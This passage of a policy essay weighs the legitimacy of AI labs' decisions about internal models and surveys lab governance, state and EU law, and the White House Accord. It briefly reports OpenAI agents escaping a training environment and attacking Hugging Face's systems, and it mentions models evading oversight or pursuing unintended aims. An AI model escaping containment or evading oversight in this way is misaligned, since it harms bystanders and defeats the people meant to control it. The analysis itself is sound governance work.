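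**Minimal moral acceptability** requires that an institution not persist in serious injustice, above all by violating the least controversial human rights, such as those to physical security and subsistence. A lab that proves theorems passes easily. Ignoring malaria would not make it fail, because Buchanan and Keohane warn against "duty dumping", the assumption that an institution must do something merely because it can and nobody else is doing it. A lab that knowingly published a working attack on hospital systems would probably fail. The pace of development is harder to judge, because the criterion concerns violations of rights, and a fast lab exposes people to risks that may never turn into harm.

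The standard of comparative benefit requires an institution to provide benefits that people could not otherwise get, and the institution's claim to authority weakens if a feasible alternative would provide significantly more. Labs have produced results that nobody else had. But an alternative could keep the same lab and model while giving others a say in decisions, perhaps number theorists in which problems the lab picks and a regulator in how fast it proceeds. Nobody has shown whether this would do better than letting the lab decide alone, so it is unclear whether the lab meets the standard.

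**Institutional integrity** means that what an institution does must not differ egregiously from what it professes. Buchanan and Keohane's example of failure is the United Nations' Oil-for-Food Programme, which let Iraq sell oil to pay for food while under sanctions. More than half of the companies involved paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks. OpenAI's misleading label for its summaries of a model's attempts is a minor fault by comparison. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company wanted the governance of artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most tasks, to be "widely and fairly shared" (quoted in Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023, *Democratising AI*). A company that decides alone falls well short of that, although, oddly, a lab that had never promised to share anything would do better on this criterion.

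**Accountability** requires standards, information for the people who apply them, and a way for those people to penalise failure. Labs are already accountable to their investors and customers. But the World Bank was highly accountable too, mostly to its biggest donor countries, and Buchanan and Keohane thought this could prolong its defects. They wanted outsiders to be able to contest who holds the institution to account and by what standards. A lab that decides alone is not accountable to the people who bear the risks of a faster pace. They do not set its standards, see little of the evidence and have no direct way to penalise it.

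Outsiders often can't judge whether an institution is doing good, but they can see whether it answers their questions. Buchanan and Keohane therefore treat persistent secrecy as a sign that something is wrong, as a buyer would if a used-car seller refused to let a mechanic inspect the car. Anthropic did better than refuse when it gave METR access, but it redacted METR's report, so outsiders still can't see everything METR wrote.

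Secrecy is sometimes right. Buchanan and Keohane propose a strong presumption of openness that good reasons can overcome, and the danger of publishing instructions for breaking encryption is about as good a reason as there could be. But that danger justifies hiding only the instructions. The lab could still publish its rules for deciding whom to tell, and account for its choices once people were safe.

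Buchanan and Keohane argue that an institution's claim to legitimacy is stronger the more of the three qualities it has and the more fully it has them, though none is strictly necessary. By this standard, a lab deciding alone has a respectable claim to choose which theorems to work on but a weak claim to set the pace of AI development.

### Can openness replace a vote?

Eva Erman and Markus Furendal, political theorists at Stockholm University, would set a stricter test, since they assume that normative legitimacy requires at least a democratic minimum, even across borders. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance* (2024), they criticize discussions of AI governance for focusing on avoiding bad outcomes and neglecting how people make the decisions. They conclude that much of today's global AI governance lacks important parts of that democratic minimum.

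*The democratization of global AI governance and the role of tech companies* (2022) argues that tech companies can strengthen accountability and transparency but lack the right kind of authority to make global AI governance democratic. For example, publishing every internal report would make a lab more transparent, but it would not give the lab permission to decide for others.

Buchanan and Keohane hoped that criticism by well-informed outsiders could serve some of the same values as democracy until something better existed. Erman and Furendal think such criticism can't substitute for democracy. They have the stronger argument about what openness can achieve, since telling people a lab's plans gives them only the lowest level of influence. But Buchanan and Keohane's standard is more useful for judging a lab now, because a global electorate is unlikely to exist before the labs make their next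 decisions.

### Himmelreich's case against more participation

Others think the public already has enough authority. Johannes Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, raises five objections to the demand that more people take part in more decisions about AI, from design to deployment.

- **No need for legitimation.** The demand does not answer a real question about legitimacy. A state must justify its authority to the people it coerces, but it is not obvious that a company needs a public mandate to choose a theorem.
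- **Redundancy.** Participation overlaps with existing institutions. Legislatures, courts and agencies can already make and enforce rules for companies.
- **Cost.** Participation takes a lot of resources, and this leads to injustice. For example, a retired lawyer can more easily give up three weekends to discuss AI than a cleaner with two jobs, so an exercise meant to include more people may add to the influence of those who already have plenty.
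- **Moral short-sightedness.** Popular participation has blind spots and creates moral problems of its own. People in a meeting may simply forget about those who are not there.
- **The wrong remedy.** Participation is a poor response to the injustices that lead people to ask for it. If a hiring program discriminates against women, they need it to stop, and a majority might vote to keep it.

Himmelreich wants to make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic. This might mean that agencies explain their decisions better and answer more fully to elected politicians.

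In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) grant that democratising AI may have drawbacks. But they warn against dismissing the idea too early, and identify eight common sceptical arguments that they consider plausible but mistaken. An essay published by Publix, a centre for journalism in Berlin, offers one answer to the charge that democratising AI is redundant. The essay urges journalists and activists to resist when companies present political decisions as purely technical, and to ask who decides what counts as progress. Existing institutions may have the authority to address such questions, but they will not do so if nobody raises them.

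The charge of redundancy also holds only if existing institutions know enough to act. A legislature has authority over internal models in principle, but it can't debate a model it doesn't know about. Himmelreich could accept this and ask for better-informed agencies rather than public meetings. As for cost, organisers can pay participants and choose them by lot, as citizens' assemblies do, although this makes the exercise even more expensive.

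His objection about remedies is right for cases like the hiring program, where everyone should want a wrong put right. But when it comes to the pace of AI development, people who agree on all the facts may still disagree about how much danger to accept for earlier cures, and no court or agency can look up the answer. The case for asking the public is therefore much stronger for that decision than for the choice of a theorem.

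### Four meanings of "democratising AI"

Some of the disagreement comes from the phrase "democratising AI", which Seger and colleagues found AI companies using in four senses. Democratising *use* means letting more people use the tools. Democratising *development* means helping more people build or modify them. Democratising *profits* means sharing the money more widely, for instance through taxes or a proposed "windfall clause" that would bind a company to give away part of any enormous profits. Democratising *governance* means giving more people influence over decisions about use, development and profits.

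A lab that sells its best mathematical model cheaply to everyone has democratised its use. If number theorists complain that the lab never asked them which problems to work on, they are talking about governance. Both sides can be right, but they will keep misunderstanding each other until one of them stops using the word "democratise". Similarly, someone could accept all of Himmelreich's objections, which concern governance, and still want every university to have the model.

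The four aims can also conflict. Seger and colleagues give the example of an AI tool that designs drugs. Relatively few people would benefit much from running it themselves, but someone could use it to find new poisons. Only approved researchers could be allowed to run the tool, while everyone who needed the resulting medicines got them. If the public preferred that arrangement, democratic governance would mean letting fewer people use the tool. An essay on the site New Global Politics argues that access is at best part of democracy, which depends on a fair and equal way of making decisions together.

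Seger and colleagues, one of whom worked at Google DeepMind, conclude that governance should take precedence over wider use, development and profit-sharing, which they would rather call "broad accessibility". They consider these valuable only if they fit the interests and values of the people affected. Another reason to settle governance first is practical, since no later vote can recall a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, once they are public. Meta restricted the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers in 2023, and within about a week someone had leaked them online.

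Democratic governance can also cause harm, since a majority could vote to use a code-breaking model against a minority or another country. Seger and colleagues use legitimacy in the descriptive sense, to mean acceptance that a process was fair and well considered. A process that most people accept can still produce a serious injustice, and Buchanan and Keohane's moral minimum is needed to rule that out.

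### The state's claim

An elected government has a better claim than a lab to speak for the public. Voters can remove it, courts can hold its agencies to the law, and legislators can question its ministers. It can also force companies to hand over information and punish those that refuse, which no citizens' group can do. And it can act for people whom nobody can safely consult, such as the users of encryption that a lab has just learned to break.

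However, an elected government often has only a weak mandate on this issue. People choose a government mainly for its positions on other things, and a vote for lower taxes is little evidence of how the voter wants labs to use their internal models. Buchanan and Keohane point out that a modern state leaves a great deal to officials. The chain of delegation from voters to those officials can become so long that voters control them in name only.

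Secrecy makes this worse, because a government that learns of a weakness in encryption may want to keep it secret for its intelligence services to use, and it can classify the evidence. Buchanan and Keohane argue that public discussion can correct the harm from too much openness, but that the public has no democratic remedy when unaccountable officials act in secret. Moving a decision from a secretive company to a secretive agency may therefore give the public no more influence. Closed hearings before a committee of legislators would help if the members understood the testimony.

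States are also open to capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the interests it is supposed to control. Labs have money and expertise, and governments want the growth and military advantages that AI may bring. Buchanan and Keohane cite Randall Stone's finding that the IMF in the 1990s regularly relaxed its lending rules for countries with rich and powerful patrons. A government that depends on three or four labs could easily relax its rules for them too.

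The hardest objection to meet is that a state is accountable only to its own citizens. The American government has real authority over an American lab, but to a hospital patient in Lagos that authority is only slightly less foreign than the lab's own. American voters might accept a faster pace because much of the profit would come to the United States, while people everywhere would share the danger. Buchanan and Keohane consider this disregard for foreigners a deep flaw in democracy as ordinarily understood, and think international institutions can help correct it.

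These weaknesses matter less for some decisions than others. The state has a strong claim to stop a lab from publishing a dangerous method, because it is already responsible for protecting people from attack. It also has a better claim than the lab to limit the pace of research, though it needs agreements with other states to represent most of the people at risk. It has no comparable claim to choose which theorems a private model should prove.

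### Nationalisation, licensing and private verifiers

Even people who accept the state's authority disagree about how the state should use it. Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, argued against both public ownership of the labs and a licensing system in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* (April 2026). He wrote it just after Anthropic held back from general release a model called Mythos, which the company thought could disable software that banks, power plants and armed forces rely on.

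Ball argued that nationalisation would damage the dynamism that keeps America and its allies ahead. Foreigners make up as much as half of the research staff at leading labs, and he doubted that a government project modelled on the Manhattan Project could employ them. He also doubted that taxpayers would spend hundreds of billions or even trillions of dollars on data centres when many already dislike the privately funded ones.

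He found licensing, of the kind the US Food and Drug Administration applies to medicines, less drastic but still unworkable. The risks of a general-purpose technology are so varied that he could not imagine one body understanding them all. He also thought that the industry and its opponents would both pressure the licensing body, and that it would concentrate too much power over a technology that affects everything.

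These arguments are mostly about results. They suggest that a state-run lab would do worse research, but they do not show that a private lab has the right to decide for everyone else. The argument about staff also depends on hiring rules that a government could change. Ball's worry about one public body controlling so fundamental a technology is serious, but it also applies to control by the chief executives of a handful of labs.

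Ball proposed national transparency rules for the gravest risks, such as cyber-attacks and biological weapons, and more money for government testing. Private organisations such as METR and Apollo Research would inspect the labs and check that their safeguards matched their claims. This would deal with part of the secrecy problem without requiring one agency to understand everything.

The rules for such inspections would have to specify who controls the report, because an inspector can't inform the public if the lab is allowed to remove the most useful findings. Even if inspectors confirm a lab's claims, they haven't shown that the risk is acceptable. Ball would let federal officials ask the inspectors questions, but he rejects the licensing body that could refuse permission, so his plan would leave most decisions about acceptable risk to the labs.

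## Who decides now: company boards, safety policies and law

A lab's executives make most decisions about its internal models. Boards can overrule them, and a few governments receive reports. A board's powers and whom it answers to vary by company, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have quite different legal structures.

### OpenAI

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit with the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Its business is now a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls the corporation, though OpenAI had originally planned to end that control. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes how the state's attorney general,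 Kathy Jennings, reviewed the plan for a year and, with Rob Bonta of California, pressed OpenAI to change it.

The detailed terms are in a memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025). Only the foundation's board can appoint the corporation's directors, and it can also remove them. The corporation needs the foundation's written approval to change its mission. The foundation's board picks its own new members, so no shareholder, government or member of the public appoints them.

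The Safety and Security Committee, part of the foundation's board, is the most powerful body on safety. It can demand safeguards and can halt a model's release even if the model has passed the company's own risk tests. When the corporation's directors deal with safety and security, they may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

It is less clear whether the committee can stop internal research. The memorandum gives it oversight of safety practices in development and deployment, with "an effective approval right" over what the corporation does about them. A lawyer could argue that this covers a dangerous internal experiment, but the memorandum mentions only halting a release. If OpenAI's researchers wanted an unreleased model to design its own successor and the committee thought this unsafe, it could certainly demand precautions. It could probably also stop the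 work, though the company might dispute its authority to do so. The committee would have no role if the researchers wanted to use the model for number theory instead of malaria research, because that choice raises no safety question.

The committee's independence is also in doubt. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a review by critics of the restructuring, says that nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the board of the corporation they are supposed to control. Two of the nine are bank chief executives whom OpenAI appointed in July as it considered going public, according to Dina's *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (2026). The two directors who serve only the foundation are Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September, about six weeks before the deadline for finding a second such director.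 Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), from a coalition that had opposed OpenAI's plans, was more favorable. It counted 20 concessions and called the outcome a substantial improvement on the first proposal, though still contrary to the charitable mission. That seems fair, since the first proposal would have left the nonprofit with no control.

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026), a former trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, puts the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. These are personal estimates, not the output of a model. He adds that the industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to make the risk acceptable. He holds this view as a member of the committee while the research continues. This may be partly because he thinks an acceptable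 level of risk would require coordination within and between countries, which no company's committee can provide.

The directors of OpenAI's foundation owe their duties to its mission and its public beneficiaries. Under Delaware law the attorney general represents those beneficiaries, whom the state's announcement identifies as "all of humanity", but Delaware's attorney general, Jennings, answers to the voters of a state with about a million people. California's attorney general, Bonta, has more regular contact with OpenAI. Senior managers must be available to meet his office every quarter, and some foundation directors twice a year. OpenAI must also give 21 days' notice before a change of control or mission, and Bonta can hire experts to review the change at OpenAI's expense.

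But OpenAI need not tell either official before it trains a model or starts using one internally. The public gets a yearly report on progress toward the mission. A citizen can write to an attorney general, but courts generally leave it to that official to enforce a charity's duties. Bonta did exercise oversight by beginning an investigation, but only after OpenAI's agents had, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, escaped from a training environment in July 2026 and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

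### Anthropic

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but no charity controls it, so no attorney general oversees it on humanity's behalf. It has the Long-Term Benefit Trust instead. Anthropic wrote in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) that the trust's special class of shares lets it elect some of the company's directors, and eventually a majority. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, serve for a year at a time and choose their own successors.

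The trust therefore has direct power over who sits on the board, but only indirect power over research. The trustees could not order a halt to an internal experiment they thought reckless. They would have to replace directors and wait for the new ones to overrule the chief executive, which might take longer than the experiment. The trustees must pursue the long-term benefit of humanity, but nobody holds them to this on humanity's behalf. A large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Those shareholders became a more varied group on 19 November, when Anthropic raised $81 billion in the largest stock market debut on record, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

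Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how the company assesses dangerous capabilities and what safeguards it plans. Anthropic wrote the policy and can change it. In February 2026 it dropped a promise to stop training more capable models whenever its safeguards were not ready, regardless of what its rivals did. It also wrote a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to satisfy California's law. Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic has thereby shown it will make one submission for the law and another "for real". As a result, the state can hold Anthropic to the framework but not necessarily to the policy that guides its researchers.

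Outside evaluators now see some of this from inside the companies. In an autumn essay, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving them "employee-like access", and OpenAI made a similar promise. Mowshowitz reports that neither lab has delivered all of it, because even a well-meaning company has intellectual property to keep secret. Evaluators can warn the company and, where it lets them, the public, but they can't stop anything the company does.

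### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind is part of Google, whose parent company is Alphabet, and has no foundation or trust. Its head, Demis Hassabis, reports to Google's chief executive. Alphabet's shareholders elect its board, but Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold shares with ten votes each and together control just over half of the votes, so the two of them can decide who sits on it. DeepMind spent years seeking a more independent legal structure, but the Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had refused.

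Since September 2025, DeepMind's safety policy, the Frontier Safety Framework, has provided for safety reviews before the company makes large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. Councils of the company's managers and researchers oversee these reviews. The councils answer to executives, who answer to Alphabet's board, and nobody outside this chain has to approve such use.

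If executives at each lab wanted to run the same risky experiment with an internal model, those at OpenAI would face a committee with a legal duty to put safety before profit. Those at Anthropic would face a board that outsiders help to choose, and those at DeepMind would face only their own colleagues and superiors. All of these people are insiders or chosen by insiders, and none of the structures gives the public even a right to know about the experiment.

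### Mythos and the six-week delay

Anthropic used this discretion in April 2026, when it held back Mythos because the model was skilled at breaking into software. It gave access first to a selected group of technology companies and other organisations so they could repair their systems. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical newsletter by a software engineer, Anthropic held the model back from February to June, and Amodei later wrote that the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result.

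The decision to withhold the model was easy to defend, since a bank is better off if its engineers find a security hole before a thief does. But Anthropic alone decided whom to protect first. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, accepted that people saw the withholding as an attempt to be responsible, but objected that a safety regime that "depends on which CEO is in charge" is no regime. Anthropic's staff could also keep using the model while outsiders could not buy it, so a measure to protect the public widened the gap between the lab and everyone else.

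The second decision was about the pace of development. Anthropic put off its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, from November to January to improve security and alignment, which means making a model behave as people intend. WPXI reports that no incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic will extend it if safety has not improved enough by January. On 30 November, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that AI companies should go slowly enough for safety work to keep up, but rejected a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable".

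Anthropic also adopted an experimental rule that for 14 days after training each new frontier model, its staff may not use the model for research aimed at making later models more capable. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* likens the rule to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor. The rule exempts safety research, and Anthropic decides what counts as safety research, so the rule's effect depends a good deal on how honestly the company draws the line. The article also reports that Anthropic moved more than 100 people from capabilities work to alignment and security.

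Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, so the delay might set Anthropic back against its competitors. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The estimate comes from a model of AI progress and could easily be off by a factor of several, but even ten times the figure would be less than six weeks. The delay can matter to Anthropic and still have such a small effect on dangerous capabilities because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continued while the large training run was on hold, and its competitors did not pause.

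Outsiders also can't easily check that the delay took place. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the new one. It also found the delay in the company's October share prospectus, which told investors that Anthropic had recently put off a training run "for more than a month". Tech Trenches takes this as evidence that something was postponed, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risks. It also takes the earlier disclosure as a reason not to treat the November announcement as a new sacrifice. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the essay, but index funds were due to buy the stock that day anyway, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

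If the forecasters are roughly right, a lab that slows down alone can do almost nothing for the public. This weakens the argument that the pace of AI should be left to each company's conscience. Amodei seems to agree, since most of his essay is about legislation.

### State laws

California has the most relevant law in force. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and earn more than $500 million a year. These developers must publish a report on a new model before deploying it, which the act defines as making it available to others. This requirement doesn't cover models used only inside the company, but other parts of the act do.

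The act also requires each large developer to publish a framework that explains, among other things, how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model will evade oversight. The act defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident of certain kinds will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The developer must send a summary of its assessments of internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. It must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

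The public can read the framework, except for anything the company removes as a trade secret or a security risk. It cannot see the summaries, which the act exempts from public records requests. Members of the public can report a critical safety incident to the office, but they will seldom know of one. Employees who work on these risks are more likely to know, and the act protects them from retaliation. Only the attorney general can sue a company for breaking the rules. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is small for a company that has just raised $81 billion.

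In the example of a model that designs its successor, OpenAI would need to publish a policy on such work and follow it when assessing the risks. A state official might read a summary some weeks after the work had begun, but could not forbid it. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, OpenAI wrote to California's governor after the Hugging Face incident to ask for a stronger law with shutdown controls and independent audits.

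New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. After she signed it, the legislature revised it to follow California's text closely, so it too covers internal use through frameworks and risk assessments. It gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident and sets up an office within the state's financial regulator to receive the reports. As in California, citizens can't sue a lab under the law.

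Both laws face federal opposition. Hatheway notes that the White House issued an executive order against state regulation of AI in December 2025. An executive order can't repeal a state law, but Congress could override both laws.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act (2024) is much broader than either state law, but it regulates internal research less. It exempts models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research, as well as research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. An explanatory recital at the start of the act adds that the duties on general-purpose models should not apply to a model used purely for internal processes, unless those processes are essential to a product for others or affect people's rights.

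Lawyers could argue about how far this exemption applies to a lab. A model that helps to build next year's product is arguably essential to that product. If a lab later sells the model in Europe, it must have assessed the most serious risks from the model's development as well as its use. The European Commission's guidelines treat the model's life as starting with its main training run. The exemption matters most for a model that never leaves the lab. A lab could use such a model for years to prove theorems or train its successors, and perhaps have no obligations to the Commission for that model.

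The Commission's AI Office receives information about the most capable models and reports of serious incidents. The Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models only since August 2026. Anyone may complain to a national authority about a breach of the act, which is more than the American laws offer. But the Commission enforces the rules for these models, and a complaint does not require it to take action. A panel of independent scientists can formally alert the Commission to a dangerous model, but this gives experts input only on models they know exist.

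### The White House Accord

The federal government has relied on companies' promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's term for AI) with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the accord as voluntary.

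On paper, the accord covers more of the labs' internal work than the EU's law does. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes its four layers. A company monitors its models during both training and deployment, especially for skills in cyber-attacks and in biological and chemical weapons, and makes sure the models do not break into other systems. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, an external auditor checks it again, and an independent committee of the board receives the findings and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

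The accord had no deadlines until the administration met the companies on 3 December. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum standards in place. The wording on board review is weaker. The companies "will aim to have" a board committee review their compliance by the same day, according to the White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

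The accord names no common auditor, so each company chooses and pays its own, and the companies will work out the standards among themselves. The auditor reports to the board. Neither the government nor the public has a stated right to see the findings. An audit could still help, because a director who has read an unfavorable report can't later claim ignorance. But METR's experience at Anthropic suggests that letting a company edit the report may limit what the public learns from it.

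Other federal arrangements are also informal. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models under voluntary agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, according to Hatheway. Officials can also make requests, as the National Security Agency did when it asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. The Federal Trade Commission can compel answers, and in October it demanded documents from both labs about their safety incidents. But its authority comes from consumer protection law, which is better suited to dealing with misleading products than risky experiments.

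### Bills before Congress

The proposals in Congress range from a ban to something close to the present system. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Casar: "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better." A ban on building such a system would necessarily cover internal models. It would also need a test for when a model has become too powerful to control, preferably one that can be applied before the model is finished.

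In October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that the bill would not have required evaluators to have a licence, and would have let the government block a model only if it showed a court that there was an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic said that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to change it.

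Six weeks later, Amodei's essay proposed considerably tougher rules, including risk assessments of internal training and use, and mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license. Evaluators would work inside the labs. Regulators could block the training, not only the release, of a model that passed certain levels of capability without matching safeguards. A lab would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop a successor, so that AI could not improve itself without human involvement. Anthropic's own wait is 14 days, less than a quarter of the shortest period it wants Congress to impose on everyone. Amodei also opposed broad limits on state laws, in passages that Mowshowitz quotes, and wrote that obeying an AI law should not protect a company from lawsuits.

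Lobbyists often propose less in private than their employers do in public, so the leaked draft may be the better guide to what Anthropic would accept. The backlash may also have changed the company's mind. The next text it gives to legislators will be better evidence than either document. Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to start again.

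The table applies the levels of influence to the main rules. "Informed" here means that people learn something, though not necessarily enough to judge.

| Rule | Does it cover unreleased models? | Who receives the information? | What can an ordinary citizen set in motion? | Public's level of influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's undertakings to Delaware and California (2025) | Partly: the safety committee oversees development, but its stated power to halt concerns releases | The two attorneys general; the public gets a yearly report | A letter to an attorney general, who may ignore it | Informed |
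| California's SB 53 (in force) | Yes, through published policies and risk summaries | Office of Emergency Services; the public sees the policies | A report of a safety incident | Informed |
| New York's RAISE Act (due January 2027) | Yes, much as in California | A new state office; the public sees the policies | No legal action | Informed |
| EU AI Act (in force for general-purpose models) | Mostly not, unless the lab later puts the model on the market | The Commission's AI Office | A complaint, with no right to a particular response | Informed, mainly about released models |
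| White House Accord (voluntary) | Yes, including training | The company's board and its auditor | Nothing | None |
| Amodei's principles (a proposal) | Yes, including a power to block training | Regulators and evaluators | Nothing specified | Depends on the bill |

No rule in force takes the public past the first level. None requires a lab to answer the public's objections or wait for anyone's consent. People can influence the rules by voting, and they can sue under ordinary liability law only after a model has injured them, but both routes are slow.

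The rules also cover only part of what labs decide. They deal with catastrophic risk, so they affect the pace of research and the handling of dangerous findings. They give outsiders no say in which scientific problems a lab takes up, how it publishes a proof or which scientists may use the model. Even on the pace of development, the laws require a lab to write down its risks but let the lab decide whether those risks are worth taking.

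### The case for safeguards behind closed doors

Many safety rules still focus on a model's release. Developers test a model, publish a report and then put the model on sale, on the assumption that little can go wrong before then. In *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, written for the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute in New York, Toh (2026) argues that safeguards must also address risky internal uses of advanced models.

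METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) had given reasons for the same conclusion. Someone in a lab could misuse a powerful model, or the model could pursue aims that nobody gave it. Even an unused model is dangerous if a thief can copy its weights. METR therefore wanted labs to test for dangerous capabilities earlier, forecast them before training, and protect whistleblowers much better, since employees are often the only people who know whether a lab is following its own policy.

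In January 2025 this was mostly a prediction. It became much harder to dismiss after OpenAI's escaped agents launched an attack from inside a training environment on a company that had bought nothing from OpenAI and agreed to nothing. A rule that applied only from release would have come too late. The incident is also a counterexample to the owner's argument that internal research doesn't affect bystanders. Research on a theorem usually doesn't, but a lab can't promise that a capable agent with a route to the internet won't affect them.

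Researchers constantly use unfinished models, often to find out what is wrong with them, so a lab that needed a permit for each experiment would do less research of every kind, including safety research. Reports on internal work can also leak, which would help competitors and spies. These are sensible objections to requiring a licence for every use, but they are much weaker against a rule that applies only when a lab starts to rely heavily on a model or gives it access to outside systems. California has taken a step in this direction by requiring large developers to explain how they review the risks before they use a model "extensively" inside the company.

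### Should labs use only the models they have released?

A more drastic idea, circulated on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, is that labs should do their own research only with models they have already released. The attraction is that the rules on release would also govern internal use, without anyone having to write new ones. A model could not help design its successor until it had passed whatever tests a public launch requires. Mathematicians would have the same model as the people competing with them, and outsiders could find out what a lab's researchers were working with by trying it.

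AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* argues against a large gap between public and internal models, though not for this particular rule. It warns that such a gap makes AI more likely to advance faster than society can understand it or react. Wide access also spreads power among more people and gives safety researchers better models to study. The paper's concern is an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves AI in a runaway process that only the leading company and a few senior officials can see.

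Mythos is a difficult case for the proposal. Under a strict rule, Anthropic could either have released the model in the spring, with its skill at breaking into software intact, or have left it unused in research until June. A company under commercial pressure might well have released it. More people would then have had a dangerous tool because of a rule meant to keep one lab from having it alone. Supporters could allow an exception for defensive and safety work, as Anthropic's 14-day rule does, but someone would have to decide what qualified, and a lab making that decision could describe much of its research as safety work.

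The word "released" would leave a loophole too. A lab might offer a model to a dozen partners, or to anyone at a million dollars a month, and say that it had complied. Even after a real release, the lab would have far more computing power than its customers. It could run thousands of copies on a problem where a university could afford three, so university mathematicians would have the same model but not an equal chance of solving the problem. The rule might also speed up the field as a whole, because competitors could learn from each model sooner.

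Some of these problems would be smaller if supervised access counted as release under the rule. A lab could use a model for research once independent evaluators, and perhaps some university scientists, had had access to it for a fixed period. The lab could then keep a dangerous model off the market without hiding its existence from outsiders. This is similar to combining Amodei's waiting period with his embedded evaluators, but the evaluators would need to be free to publish their findings. Somebody would also need the legal right to inspect a lab's computing records, because otherwise only the company would know if it had broken the rule.

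## Earlier disputes over who controls risky research

Cambridge, Massachusetts, once gave laypeople far more influence over risky research than any current rule gives the public over AI labs. In 1976 the city asked a board of residents, none of them a working research scientist, whether biologists at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) could safely do a new kind of genetic experiment. Early in 1977 it made the board's advice law. Scientists, universities and federal agencies took quite different approaches to other disputes of the period and to a later one over bird flu.

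### The pause on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA out of one organism and splice it into another, a technique called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Another biologist telephoned him in 1971 to object, and Berg postponed the experiment (Fredrickson, 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*). By 1973 a new enzyme had made splicing so easy that researchers at a conference asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards, and the academy put Berg in charge of doing so.

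In July 1974 a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to put off experiments that could give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that spliced in genes from animal viruses. The committee had no power to enforce the pause, but it claimed authority on behalf of the people who understood the work. It called them to a meeting in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, told the participants that if they could not agree, there was nobody else to turn to.

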